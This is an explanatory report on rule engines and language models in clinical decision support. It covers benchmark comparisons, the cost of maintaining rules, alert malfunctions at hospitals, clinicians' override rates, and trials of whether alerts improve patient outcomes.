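Nair and colleagues tested a hybrid system on 300 tax problems from RuleArena. Older open models extracted the facts, and a logic program made the decision. The hybrid solved 31% of the problems, while the models alone never exceeded 10%. Xiao and Cai later gave the same problems to newer but still fairly small models and let them apply the rules themselves. With the corrected answer key, GPT-6 Luna solved 87%, Haiku 5.5 solved 75% and Gemma 4 31B solved 73%. Nair and colleagues required exact answers and Xiao and Cai allowed a small tolerance, but that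 is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The hybrid scored exactly 31% with all four extraction models, which suggests that its tax rules were incomplete. Nair and colleagues acknowledge gaps in some of their rule sets.

Hybrids do much better when the encoded rules are good. On airline fees, Nair and colleagues' system scored between 94% and 100% with three of the four models, while prompting reached at most 38%. The system's scores also stayed high when they reworded the questions.

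Some low scores for models came from faulty tests. The published scorer for a set of 96 tax questions deleted decimal points, so it treated an answer of $259,487.13 as about $26 million. Xiao and Cai tested three models, and each got 8 or 9 answers right with that scorer. After Xiao and Cai repaired it, the same answers gave each model 87 to 91 right, although the scorer accepts errors of up to about 10%, a generous margin for a tax bill. Dou and colleagues had reported a best score of 44.4% on tax cases from the same original collection, but they used older models, picked 35 hard cases and allowed an error of only one dollar.

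*RuleTrek* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 recent models on harder problems, with facts scattered across several files and about nine interacting rules per problem. GPT-6.1-Sol did best, scoring 60.4 out of 100 when it was given the relevant rules and 55.3 when it also had to find them. These scores combine the correctness of the answer with the quality of the reasoning, so they are lower than accuracy alone would be. With the rules supplied, the best model scored 92.3 on tax but only 31.7 on database administration. When models had to find the rules, their average score fell from 76.5 on problems with at most three rules to 23.6 on those with fourteen or more. *RuleTrek* did not test a rule engine on the same files. Someone would have had to extract the facts for the engine first, and extracting them was part of the difficulty for the models.

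Models can misapply even simple rules. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) planted rules that tied a decision to particular words. The study's models with at least 3 billion parameters followed these rules 85% to 96% of the time. But when a text contained "velvetwood" instead of the trigger word "velvet", they were right in only 28% to 31% of cases. A rule engine that compares whole words would not mistake "velvetwood" for the trigger, though one that searches for the letters "velvet" would.

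In Simpson and colleagues' test of nested exceptions, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered 61 of 68 questions about an invented spacecraft law in March 2026 and 67 in April, with the same prompt and model name. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 62 to 60, which could be chance. By April, Claude Opus 4.7 had a perfect score on this set, and both it and GPT-5.4 had one on the insurance clause. The company's engine also scored 100%, but its rules served as the answer key. Accuracy on these questions therefore no longer separates the engine from the best models, and Simpson and colleagues now rest their case mainly on stability. A hospital that tests a model in March may be using a different one under the same name in April without knowing it.

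## Writing the rules and keeping them correct

A written rule stays the same until somebody edits it, so a hospital can expect its warfarin rule to work in April as it did in March. But people have to write the rule and notice when it no longer fits the hospital's software and routines.

### From a guideline to a working rule

Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, often makes the thyroid gland underactive. A guideline might tell doctors to "monitor thyroid function during long-term treatment". A doctor can act on that sentence, but a rule engine cannot, because it doesn't specify how long "long-term" is, which test to use or how often to repeat it. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston settled these questions in a rule that amounts to this (TSH is a hormone that shows how well the thyroid is working):

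```
if    the patient has taken amiodarone for at least 1 year
and   the patient has had no TSH test in the last year
then  suggest a TSH test
```

A hospital goes through roughly these steps to produce such a rule:

1. Choose a source. Medical organisations publish differing guidelines, and guidelines go out of date.
2. Replace vague terms with values, such as "at least 1 year".
3. Write the code. Each term has to point to the right entry in the hospital's own software. At the Brigham, amiodarone was drug number 40.
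4. Test the rule on patients who should trigger it and on patients who should not. Then test the older rules again, in case the change has broken one of them.
5. Release the rule and watch how often it fires.
6. Revise it when the medicine, the software or the hospital's routines change.

Writing clinical rules is slow mainly because it needs clinicians' time. Sivasothy, Bingham and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models and conditional rules in clinical decision support systems*, point out that clinicians have to help draft the rules, evaluate them and then validate them in practice. Each stage takes several rounds with the developers, and clinicians have to put patient care ahead of this work.

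### XCON and the cost of maintenance

Revising a rule system can take more work than all the earlier stages combined. Digital Equipment Corporation used an expert system called XCON to check orders for its VAX-11 computers. Customers sometimes chose incompatible parts or left out essential ones. XCON corrected the order and worked out where each part should go in the cabinets. John McDermott's group at Carnegie Mellon University built the first version by questioning Digital's technical editors, since nobody had written down much of what they knew. The editors could reliably describe their subtasks and the order in which they did them, but found it unnatural to put numbers on their knowledge.

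The version of R1 that Digital received in 1980 had about 750 rules. According to Polit's *R1 And Beyond*, the engineers who took it over did not know the programming language, and they needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain it themselves. By then it had about 1,000 rules, and by 1984 it had 2,500. Digital eventually trained maintainers through a fourteen-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

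XCON kept growing. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that it had 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year, or roughly 60 a week. XCON still performed well enough, but it was becoming harder to change, so Digital was writing a successor in a new rule language called RIME.

Digital had to keep its rules up to date with its product catalogue. Medical knowledge probably changes more slowly than that catalogue did, but hospital rules can go wrong even when the medical knowledge behind them stays the same.

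### How rules fail in use

The Brigham's amiodarone rule began to fail in November 2009, and nobody noticed until February 2013. Adam Wright, a researcher there, was demonstrating the system when the alert failed to appear for test patients who had taken the drug for over a year and never had a thyroid test. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, traced the fault to the software's internal code for amiodarone, which had changed from 40 to 7099 while the rule still checked for 40.

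Patients already on the drug kept the old code, so their alerts continued. New patients had the new code, but the rule would not have fired during their first year anyway. The number of alerts therefore fell slowly, as old patients stopped the drug and new ones started it. Once the team knew the cause, the repair took a day.

Wright and colleagues then plotted the daily firings of all 201 active alerts in the system. They eventually described four failures, and estimated the size of each by comparing the number of alerts with the number they would have expected:

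| Rule | Cause | Duration | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | New drug code | Over 3 years | 9,774 alerts missing |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Accidental edit | 850 days | 176,708 alerts missing |
| All reminders | Software upgrade | A few days | 859,182 extra alerts |
| Drugs against blood clots in heart disease | Failure of a separate drug-classification service | 19 days | 69,592 extra alerts |

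One patient can trigger the same alert many times, so the number of patients was much smaller.

The lead rule failed because somebody had added conditions on the child's sex and smoking status and left the required values blank. The software treated a blank condition as false, so no child could trigger the rule. The person probably meant to edit a different rule. The hospital's change log, a database that staff updated manually, had no entry for this rule since 2006. The automatic log was faulty, so the investigators had to restore old backup tapes to see what the rule had looked like. A hospital that wants a named person to answer for every rule will need better records of rule changes.

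Users quickly reported the extra alerts. After the upgrade, reminders for mammograms and Pap smears appeared in the record of a healthy two-month-old boy, which any doctor would notice. Missing reminders are harder to catch because doctors see nothing to report. The upgrade also shows a limit of determinism, since the same rules and facts produced different alerts once the program that ran the rules had changed.

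Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of clinical software at their hospitals. All but two had seen such malfunctions, and 19 saw them at least once a year. Users' reports had revealed faults at 24 of the organisations, and ongoing testing had revealed them at only nine. None of the officers was totally confident of catching every fault before it reached users. The respondents came from a mailing list, so the survey can't give a national rate.

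Later work found the same causes elsewhere. In *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018) report that similar faults recurred across organisations and record systems, often after changes to codes or software upgrades. In *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022) collected nine cases involving a drug's route, meaning the way a patient takes it. A common mistake was to include routes that do not carry the drug through the whole body, as with some skin creams. Some faults caused false alerts and others suppressed real ones.

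The 2016 study recommends retesting every rule after any change to the rules and after major upgrades, using a tester who did not write the rule. It also recommends telling rule writers whenever a code changes. That would have prevented the amiodarone failure if someone had known which rules used the code.

### Searching thousands of alerts for faults

A large hospital cannot investigate every alert in this depth. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes a quicker method developed at the Mayo Clinic. From January to June 2023, Mayo's hospitals recorded 51.1 million alert events from about 3,125 different alerts. Almost 93% of these events were passive or hidden from users. About 1,500 of the alerts were interruptive, meaning they broke into the user's work, and these produced 3.7 million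 events.

The team left out drug-interaction and allergy warnings and ranked the other interruptive alerts by how often users overrode them. Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Eight of them held steady over the six months, and three rose sharply. A panel of more than thirty clinicians, managers and technical staff then looked at the trends and discussed why users dismissed these alerts. About half of the eight steady alerts existed to meet regulatory requirements, which makes them hard to remove.

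One of the rising alerts warned staff when a patient's isolation precautions did not match the recorded infection. The panel did not recognise it, so the team interviewed the people who maintained it and the people who received it. The alert surged in April 2023, mostly at one site, and came to account for almost a tenth of overrides. The technical reviewers found no error in its logic and no recent change to it, but Mayo had just stopped requiring everyone to wear masks. The alert also interrupted bedside nurses, who saw the task as the job of infection-control administrators. Mayo had originally designed the alert for those administrators, and the team recommended sending it silently to them.

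This method is good at finding alerts that fire too often, but it would probably have missed the amiodarone rule, because users cannot override an alert that never appears.

### Testing with dangerous orders

Hospitals can look for missing alerts by entering dangerous orders for test patients. The Leapfrog Group, an American organisation that publishes hospital ratings, runs such a test for order-entry software, often called CPOE. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* explains that the test uses made-up orders to mimic a physician's work and checks whether the system warns about possible harm.

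InformationWeek's *CPOE Systems Fail Leapfrog Test* reported that at 214 hospitals tested between June 2008 and January 2010, the software missed half of the routine medication errors and a third of the potentially fatal ones. Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE Systems Failed to Flag 13 Percent of Potentially Fatal Medication Orders* reported that in 2015 it missed 39% of potentially harmful orders and 13% of potentially fatal ones. This is only a rough sign of improvement, because different hospitals may have taken part. The current standard, in the Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026), requires warnings for at least 60% of common, serious prescribing errors.

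The rules for most of these errors already exist. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* tested one vendor's drug rules with all of them switched on, and they scored 94%. A hospital that buys such a product and scores far lower has probably switched rules off or connected them badly. It may have had a good reason to switch some off, since having them all on also produces many irrelevant alerts.

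The test does not cover every kind of medication error, and a warning prevents harm only if the doctor acts on it. The same paper cites an earlier finding that each 5% increase in the score was associated with 43% fewer preventable drug injuries. That is hard to believe as a general rule, because four such increases would imply about 89% fewer injuries.

### Language models as rule writers

Since writing rules takes so much of clinicians' time, several groups have used language models to write a first draft. Sivasothy and colleagues compared such drafts with PiMS, a set of triage rules for Covid-19 patients that senior clinicians had written and two hospitals had used. PiMS rates each set of symptoms and measurements that a patient submits as red, amber, green or uncertain. The researchers tried eight models, from GPT-3.5 to Grok-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet, with six styles of prompt and ten runs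 of each. They ran the drafted rules on 3,277 sets of data from 109 patients and counted how often the ratings matched those from PiMS.

In a preliminary round with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the prompts did not specify which facts to use, and many rules concerned matters such as mask wearing and curfew violations. Even with a worked example from banking, only 6 of 20 rule sets used facts comparable to those in PiMS, and these matched its ratings in 1.7% to 26.4% of cases. When the researchers supplied the list of facts, average agreement rose to between 32% and 82%, depending on the model and prompt. The highest average came from Grok-4, with prompts that asked first for a clinical protocol, then for monitoring rules, and then for code.

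Agreement varied widely between runs. Claude 4 Sonnet's ten drafts from one step-by-step prompt agreed with PiMS in 2.3% to 85.3% of cases. The drafts also tended to be too short. PiMS has 41 rules, while a typical Claude 4 Sonnet draft had 27 and typical drafts from seven of the models had between 4 and 9. In some drafts, a later rule replaced a correct amber rating with red. Others failed to mark incomplete data as uncertain, which is the same mistake as reading an empty allergy field as "no allergy".

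All eight models are well behind current ones, so these figures probably understate what a model can draft today. The comparison also counts any departure from PiMS as an error, even if the model's rule was medically better.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Heuristic Learning*, give the model patient data as well as a task. Their software works as follows:

1. A statistical step summarises the training data and picks out facts that seem to predict the outcome.
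2. The language model suggests medically sensible thresholds from the names and meanings of those facts.
3. The model writes a program from both kinds of evidence. The program either follows branches to an answer or adds up points, and its conditions look like "age at least 65 and systolic blood pressure below 90".
4. The software runs the program and reports its errors. The model makes small edits, and the software stores each valid version.
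5. The software chooses one of the stored versions by its validation results.

If a hospital later adds or retires a measurement, the model starts from the old program instead of writing a new one from scratch, though Xu and colleagues tested adaptation to new measurements only in a simulation. They report that the programs predict about as well as leading machine-learning methods, and do especially well when there are few patients or the outcome is rare.

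Fitting rules to data can produce conditions that nobody can justify. Gaaloul, Ghazal and colleagues (2026), in *Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop*, used models to repair a rule that predicts whether a self-driving car will stay in its lane. The rule predicted wrongly in 27 of 198 simulated drives. For each error, the software looked for the smallest change in conditions that would reverse the outcome. A model then received the pairs of original and changed drives and proposed a new rule in a fixed grammar, a list of the permitted symbols and the ways to combine them.

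All eight model variants cut the disagreements from 27 to 0. But the researchers counted them on the same 198 drives, so the result does not show that the new rules would work on other roads. Some edits had no basis in the stated driving conditions. One changed "greater than 0" to "between 0 and 8", which is grammatical and looks more cautious but arbitrarily excludes every value from 8 upwards. Expert raters gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 full marks for its explanation, but only 0.2 out of 1 for the validity of its conditions.

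The paper's own example has a similar problem. It starts with a rule that a moving car is safe when the vehicle in front is less than 5 units away. After a failed drive at 4.2 units, the model lowers the limit to 4.1. The new rule fits the data, but any driver who read it would object that it counts cars as safe only when they follow even more closely.

### What a reviewer can catch

Using a model to draft rules brings back part of the problem that rules were meant to remove, because the drafts vary from run to run and nobody can fully explain why a draft uses 8 rather than 10. Once people approve a draft, every patient gets the same rule, even if the model is later updated. Any mistake the reviewers miss is also repeated for every patient with the relevant facts.

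Reviewers should find wrong conditions, such as a reversed inequality, easier to spot than missing rules. They could ask the model to cite a guideline sentence for each condition and check the citations, which would expose an invented upper limit. To notice missing rules, a clinician who reads four sensible triage rules has to think of the dozens that are absent, and the most important of those cover rare emergencies. Running the draft on old charts helps if those charts include such emergencies.

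Sivasothy and colleagues expect drafts to save clinicians time, but they did not measure this, and correcting a poor draft could take as long as writing a good one. None of these experiments measured how many of a model's mistakes a reviewer would miss. This gap matters for hybrid systems such as MedDEx, whose developers also used models to help write the rules.

### Are written rules really readable?

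Reviewers of a draft assume that they can understand its rules by reading them. John Wentworth disputes this in a LessWrong post, *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. Wentworth takes a small diagram in which the season affects rain and the use of a sprinkler, and both make the pavement wet. Words like "rain" and "sprinkler" make the diagram seem easy to understand, but the program does not use them. It would run the same way if someone replaced them with random strings or used the same mathematics to model sleep. Wentworth argues that interpreting a system means finding out what its internal parts correspond to in the world, and that labelling a part does not establish this, whether the part is a variable in a diagram or a neuron called a "tree detector".

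*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) had already questioned the common claim that simple linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. A reviewer of Wentworth's post accepts the point about labels but finds the title too strong, because size matters. A system that needs 5 unlabelled quantities is clearly easier to understand than one that needs 5,000 for the same task, though people would understand neither if the numbers were a trillion and a quadrillion.

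The amiodarone failure supports Wentworth's point. A doctor who read "if the patient has taken amiodarone for at least 1 year" would have found nothing wrong with it, because the fault was in the link between the word "amiodarone" and the number 40. At Mayo, even a careful reading of the isolation alert's logic did not explain why the alert had become a nuisance.

The lead rule, however, is evidence that explicit rules are easier to inspect than large neural networks. Once the investigators had recovered the old version, they could see the two stray conditions and work out why no child triggered the alert. Nobody can yet read a large neural network in this way. A hospital can also check the link between a name and a code more easily than Wentworth's argument suggests, because it keeps a table of drug codes, while nobody has a comparable table for neurons.

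This advantage weakens as the rule set grows. XCON's maintainers could read any one of its 6,200 rules, but the product knowledge had become too complex for one person, so they had to specialise in parts of it. A hospital with a few hundred rules can still have someone read each one before release. With thousands of interacting rules, it will have to rely mostly on tests and monitoring, as it would with a learned model, although staff can still read the relevant rules after a test fails.

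## How clinicians respond to rule-based alerts

Even a correct, well-maintained rule can raise mostly false alarms, because dangerous orders are rare. Suppose doctors place 10,000 orders and 100 of them are dangerous. A rule fires on 90% of the dangerous orders (its sensitivity) and stays silent on 90% of the safe ones (its specificity):

| | Dangerous orders | Safe orders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
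| Alert | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| No alert | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 alerts, about 8%, point to a real problem. This share is the rule's positive predictive value (PPV). If p is the share of orders that are dangerous, here 0.01, then

PPV = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)) = 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099) ≈ 0.083.

A doctor who dismissed all 1,080 alerts without reading them would be right 92% of the time, and would let 90 dangerous orders through.

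Raising the rule's sensitivity would hardly increase the share of its alerts that are correct. If the rule caught all 100 dangerous orders with the same specificity, 9% of its alerts would be correct. Raising the specificity to 99% instead would cut the false alarms from 990 to 99, and nearly half of the alerts would be correct.

False alarms are also why adding a rule can make patients less safe. Suppose the first rule correctly flags 90 dangerous orders and doctors act on 80% of those alerts, stopping 72. The hospital then adds a second rule, which catches 5 of the 10 dangerous orders that the first one missed but raises 900 more false alarms. If doctors still act on 80% of the correct alerts, they stop 76 dangerous orders. If the extra interruptions lower that share to 70%, they stop about 67, fewer than before. The 70% is invented, but the share only has to fall from 80% to below 76%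 for the second rule to do more harm than good.

### How often clinicians override alerts

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled published override rates for drug-interaction alerts such as the warfarin warning. The average was 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. Of the 44 studies in the review, 25 reported how often clinicians accepted or overrode alerts, and only five assessed clinical outcomes.

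Override rates can be even higher for allergy alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) reports that software at the University of Alabama at Birmingham Hospital raised 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023, about 280 a day, and that prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. They still overrode 98.5% of alerts when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening, such as anaphylaxis.

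Many of these alerts had weak grounds. Only 9.7% concerned the exact drug in the patient's allergy record, and the rest a related one. In 70% of cases the patient had received the prescribed drug before, and in 52% they had done so after someone recorded the allergy. Masud and colleagues suggest that the hospital might be able to suppress 52% to 70% of its allergy alerts because these patients presumably tolerate the drug. The records in the study show only that patients received a drug, which is weaker evidence of tolerance than a note that they took it without a reaction.

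They also suggest that prescribers dismiss nearly all alerts out of habit. Doctors at the hospital told them informally that they can predict the false alarms and then pick a meaningless reason from the menu, such as the default. Prescribers dismissed alerts for mild and life-threatening reactions at almost equal rates, which fits this explanation.

Clinicians in Boston were more selective than those in Alabama. Topaz, Seger and colleagues (2015), in *High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts*, studied allergy alerts for opioid painkillers at two large hospitals from 2004 to 2013. Clinicians overrode more than 90% of the alerts about a related drug, but about 70% to 76% when the drug exactly matched the allergy record. The override rate was lowest, at 69.9%, for exact matches with a life-threatening reaction. In Alabama, an exact match made almost no difference to the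 override rate (98.7%, against 99% or less for related drugs).

The Boston override rate rose from 85.1% at the start of the period to 89.7% in 2013, while the yearly number of alerts rose from 10,500 to 55,048. Topaz and colleagues know of no major change to the software, and they point out that opioid prescribing grew strongly in those years, which would by itself produce more alerts. The number of alerts that clinicians accepted also grew, from roughly 1,600 to 5,700 a year when calculated from the rates and totals, so the higher override rate does not establish that the volume of alerts wore clinicians down. Of the recorded reactions, 38% were probably side effects such as nausea rather than allergies. Hospital doctors said in interviews that they were reluctant to correct such entries because they saw this as the job of the patient's regular doctor, so the same false alarm could recur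 at every admission.

### Which overrides are mistakes

An override is only a mistake if the clinician should have followed the alert. To find out, researchers have experts review a sample of overrides against guidelines and the patient's chart. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, collected 23 observational studies of overrides, and the experts' verdicts varied enormously:

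| Type of alert | Overrides that experts judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 63.4% to 100% |
| Drug interaction | 0% to 95% |
| Dose | 43.9% to 88.8% |
| Kidney function | 27% to 87.5% |
| Drugs unsuitable for older patients | 14.3% to 57% |

Reviewers within each study agreed well, with kappa scores from 0.79 to 0.97. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and a score of 1 is perfect agreement. But each team wrote its own criteria, and two reviewers can agree closely even when the criteria they share are wrong. The range of 0% to 95% for drug interactions probably reflects the criteria and the choice of alerts as much as the clinicians' behavior.

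Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, studied drug interaction alerts at 36 primary-care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, where a committee had already removed many unimportant alerts. Over three years, clinicians accepted 40% of the 24,849 alerts the software raised. The researchers randomly sampled eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates. Experts judged 338 of these 496 overrides (68.2%) appropriate. The share may be higher among clinicians in general, because the sample included only the heaviest overriders.

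It may also be too generous, because it counted overrides that clinicians justified by promising to act. In 121 of the overrides that the experts accepted, the clinician had selected the reason "will monitor as recommended", but the charts showed that clinicians did the monitoring in only 43 of these cases (35.5%). Across all reasons, clinicians carried out the intended action in 214 cases, or 43% of the whole sample.

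Fourteen of the overrides concerned warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The experts classed only one override in the whole sample as inappropriate because of bleeding, so they must have accepted nearly all of the 14, presumably because they assumed somebody would check the patient's clotting. The study allowed three weeks for that blood test, which is generous because many courses of the antibiotic are over by then. Overriding the warfarin alert is reasonable if the doctor books the test but not if the doctor forgets it. The two cases look the same in the override log because the doctor ticks the same reason in both.

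The review by Poly and colleagues also lists a study by several of the same researchers, in which experts judged just 12% of the overrides of interaction alerts appropriate. That study covers the same three years and has the same override rate, 60.2%, so the two studies seem to have drawn on the same alerts. Slight and colleagues chose the clinicians who overrode alerts most often, which should have made their figure the lower of the two, so the difference most likely comes from the criteria for judging overrides appropriate.

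In intensive care, where staff watch patients continuously, clinicians override about 90% of drug interaction alerts, and about 84% of those overrides appear appropriate, according to *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*. Masud and colleagues cite earlier work that linked inappropriate overrides to a sixfold increase in the risk of drug injuries, although sicker patients, who take more drugs, may account for part of that link.

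### What the override rate cannot prove

Hospitals usually blame high override rates on alert fatigue, a decline in attention caused by too many alerts or too many irrelevant ones. Few researchers have measured it. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews that reported figures on alerts. Only one gave a working definition of alert fatigue, and it used the number of alerts as a proxy. Only three reported how many overrides were appropriate or inappropriate.

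The right remedy depends on why clinicians override alerts. Ray and colleagues argue that fatigued clinicians would override different kinds of alerts at similar rates, because they no longer distinguish between them. In one study they discuss, interaction alerts had the most inappropriate overrides but not the most overrides overall. Clinicians in that study may have underestimated the danger of interactions in particular, or the alerts may have been badly designed. In either case, cutting the number of alerts might do little good and could remove a needed warning, while stating the danger more clearly might help.

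They propose measuring fatigue as a significant and lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. A hospital would have to review a sample of responses when it introduces an alert and again later, which takes far more work than counting clicks. Neither the Boston nor the Alabama study measured fatigue this way. The Boston team counted overrides for ten years without judging which were appropriate, and the Alabama study covers a single year. Fatigue would produce the near-uniform rates seen in Alabama, but so would a system in which almost every alert is useless.

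Override rates also don't measure what clinicians do after they close an alert. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined an alert for patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure. Doctors overrode it 59.6% of the time and postponed it another 14.6%. When they placed one of its suggested orders, they usually left it unsigned. The alert would count as a failure if it were judged by these figures alone.

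A trial randomly assigned the doctors in 15 clinics to see a blood pressure alert or not. Among patients whose doctors saw it, 49.9% received care in line with its advice, compared with 34.6% of the others, and their blood pressure fell more. Many doctors had apparently read the advice, dismissed the alert and acted later. The alert appeared as soon as they opened the chart, often before they had spoken to the patient, and their most common reason for overriding it was that they planned to measure the blood pressure again.

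Clinicians can also accept an alert by mistake. The alert came with a drug order already ticked, and Samal and colleagues found four cases in which a doctor seems to have signed it by accident. One patient noticed a blood-pressure drug on a visit summary and wrote to say they had never taken it. Each of these orders would have counted as a success in a tally of accepted alerts.

### What makes clinicians accept an alert

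Alerts tend to do better when they concern a specific fact about the patient that the doctor may not know. Massmann, Petry and colleagues studied such an alert at Sanford Health, an American hospital group, in *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025). Some variants of the gene CYP2C9 slow the breakdown of ibuprofen and similar painkillers, which raises the risk of side effects. When a doctor prescribed one of these painkillers to a patient known to have such a variant, the alert recommended a change. Doctors accepted 62.6% of 2,361 alerts.

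The average conceals a very large difference between patients:

| Last prescription for one of these painkillers | Alerts accepted |
|---|---|
| None on record | 96.1% |
| More than 409 days ago | 70.8% |
| Less than 409 days ago | 25.1% |

The researchers chose the 409-day limit because it separated the responses in their own data, so it may not suit another hospital. The overall pattern is still plausible, because a doctor whose patient has taken ibuprofen for years without trouble has evidence that the genetic rule doesn't use.

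Acceptance was high, but doctors may not have agreed with the advice. The alert removed the painkiller by default, so a doctor who clicked through without thinking would have accepted the removal. For patients with no earlier prescription, 81% of responses removed the drug and ordered nothing in its place. Some doctors probably decided that the patient didn't need the drug, but the study did not measure pain or side effects.

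The painkiller and allergy studies both suggest that rules should take account of the drugs a patient has already taken. The Alabama hospital might rewrite its allergy rule like this:

```
if    the patient has a recorded allergy to this drug or a related one
and   not (the patient has taken this drug since the allergy was recorded
           and no reaction followed)
then  warn
```

The exception would probably remove a large share of the false alarms, but it also requires the engine to have a record of any reaction the patient has had. A reaction may appear only in a nurse's note, and if a language model misses that note, the engine will suppress a warning that the patient needed.

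#### Fewer interruptions

Many hospitals sort alerts by severity. The practices that Slight and colleagues studied used three levels. For the most dangerous pairs of drugs, the doctor had to stop one before ordering the other. For serious pairs, the doctor could continue after giving a reason. Warnings about less serious pairs appeared on the screen without interrupting the doctor.

Nine intensive care units in the Netherlands tested a stricter selection of alerts, showing doctors only the drug interactions that are high-risk in intensive care. The units switched to the new alerts one after another in random order, so researchers could compare results before and after the switch while accounting for trends over time. Among 9,887 patients, staff gave 12% fewer high-risk drug combinations after adjustment for differences between patients. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*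 also reports that stays in intensive care became shorter and that staff properly monitored more of the remaining combinations.

This trial is some of the best evidence that a hospital can show fewer alerts and get safer prescribing. But only five of the nine units had used interaction alerts before, so in the other four the trial compared a short list of alerts with none.

A hospital cannot judge from severity alone whether an alert fits the patient. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (2025), pharmacists found that most of a system's alerts were correct in content, but many were irrelevant to the patient's situation. The hospital had set several types of alert to appear only when a doctor pressed a button to check the prescription. This avoids interruptions, but a doctor who has forgotten about the patient's warfarin and sees no reason to press the button will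 not see the alert.

#### Sending alerts to pharmacists

A pharmacist can discard false alarms before they reach the doctor. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* (2026) cites a study in which this filtering raised the positive predictive value from 20.1% to 71%, so most of the alerts that reached doctors were about real problems. The system in that paper also sends its alerts to pharmacists first. In its tests, it flagged 19% to 32% of cases, and between 14% and 57% of the flags were correct. Doctors would find it hard to handle these alerts in the middle of their work.

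Doctors also seem more likely to act on a pharmacist's objection than on a software alert. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) describes a hospital where doctors revised about 41% of the prescriptions with a software alert, but accepted 160 of 220 objections from pharmacists (73%). The pharmacists presumably objected to the clearest problems, which would explain some of the difference.

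A hospital can alert both prescribers and pharmacists. *Impact of automated pop-up alerts on simultaneous prescriptions* (2024) describes a hospital that warned prescribers about combining certain antimicrobial drugs with products containing metals, and separately warned pharmacists when they dispensed the drugs. Risky prescriptions fell after the prescriber alert was introduced, and pharmacists queried more of the remaining ones after they got their own alert. Following up on these alerts takes pharmacists' time, and they need to reach the doctor before the patient takes the drug, which is harder at night or in a small clinic.

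### Whether alerts help patients

*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that alerts improved prescribing in 58 of them (84%), though a changed prescription is only useful if the patient does better as a result. Interaction alerts were among the weaker kinds. They improved prescribing in five of the ten studies that assessed them separately, compared with nine of eleven for alerts based on laboratory results.

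The 84% is probably too optimistic. Only 13 of the studies were randomised trials, and eight of those (62%) found an improvement, compared with 50 of the other 56 (89%). Most of the others compared prescribing before and after a hospital introduced an alert, so staff training or new guidelines might also have affected the results, and only 12 accounted for seasonal differences. The count also gives a tiny improvement the same weight as a large one.

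Only about ten of the 69 studies measured patient outcomes. Seven reported benefits, such as fewer falls, less kidney damage or shorter stays. One reported more infections after surgery but described the rate as acceptable.

#### The kidney-injury trials

Alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, are among the most thoroughly tested. The rule triggers an alert when creatinine, a waste product in the blood, rises by a set amount within a set time. Because kidney injury often causes no symptoms and doctors frequently miss it, an automatic warning seemed an obvious improvement, and many hospitals introduced one without a trial.

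Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, randomly assigned 6,030 patients at six American hospitals to an alert or to usual care. In the alert group, the alert appeared whenever a doctor or other prescriber opened the patient's chart. The alert let them add the diagnosis to the patient's record and linked to a menu of tests, but did not recommend treatment for the individual patient. In the usual-care group, the software recorded when an alert would have appeared but did not show it.

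The alerts slightly changed what clinicians did. Clinicians ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% of patients in the alert group and 34.8% in the usual-care group, and recorded the diagnosis for 70% and 63% respectively. Patients in the alert group did no better. Within two weeks, 21.3% of them had died, needed dialysis or developed a more severe kidney injury, compared with 20.9% of the usual-care group. The death rate was 8.9% in both groups.

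The results differed sharply between non-teaching and teaching hospitals. At the two non-teaching hospitals, which had 765 of the patients, 59 patients (15.6%) died in the alert group and 33 (8.6%) in the usual-care group. Adjusting for the patients' condition reduced this difference but did not eliminate it. At the four teaching hospitals, slightly fewer patients died in the alert group, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

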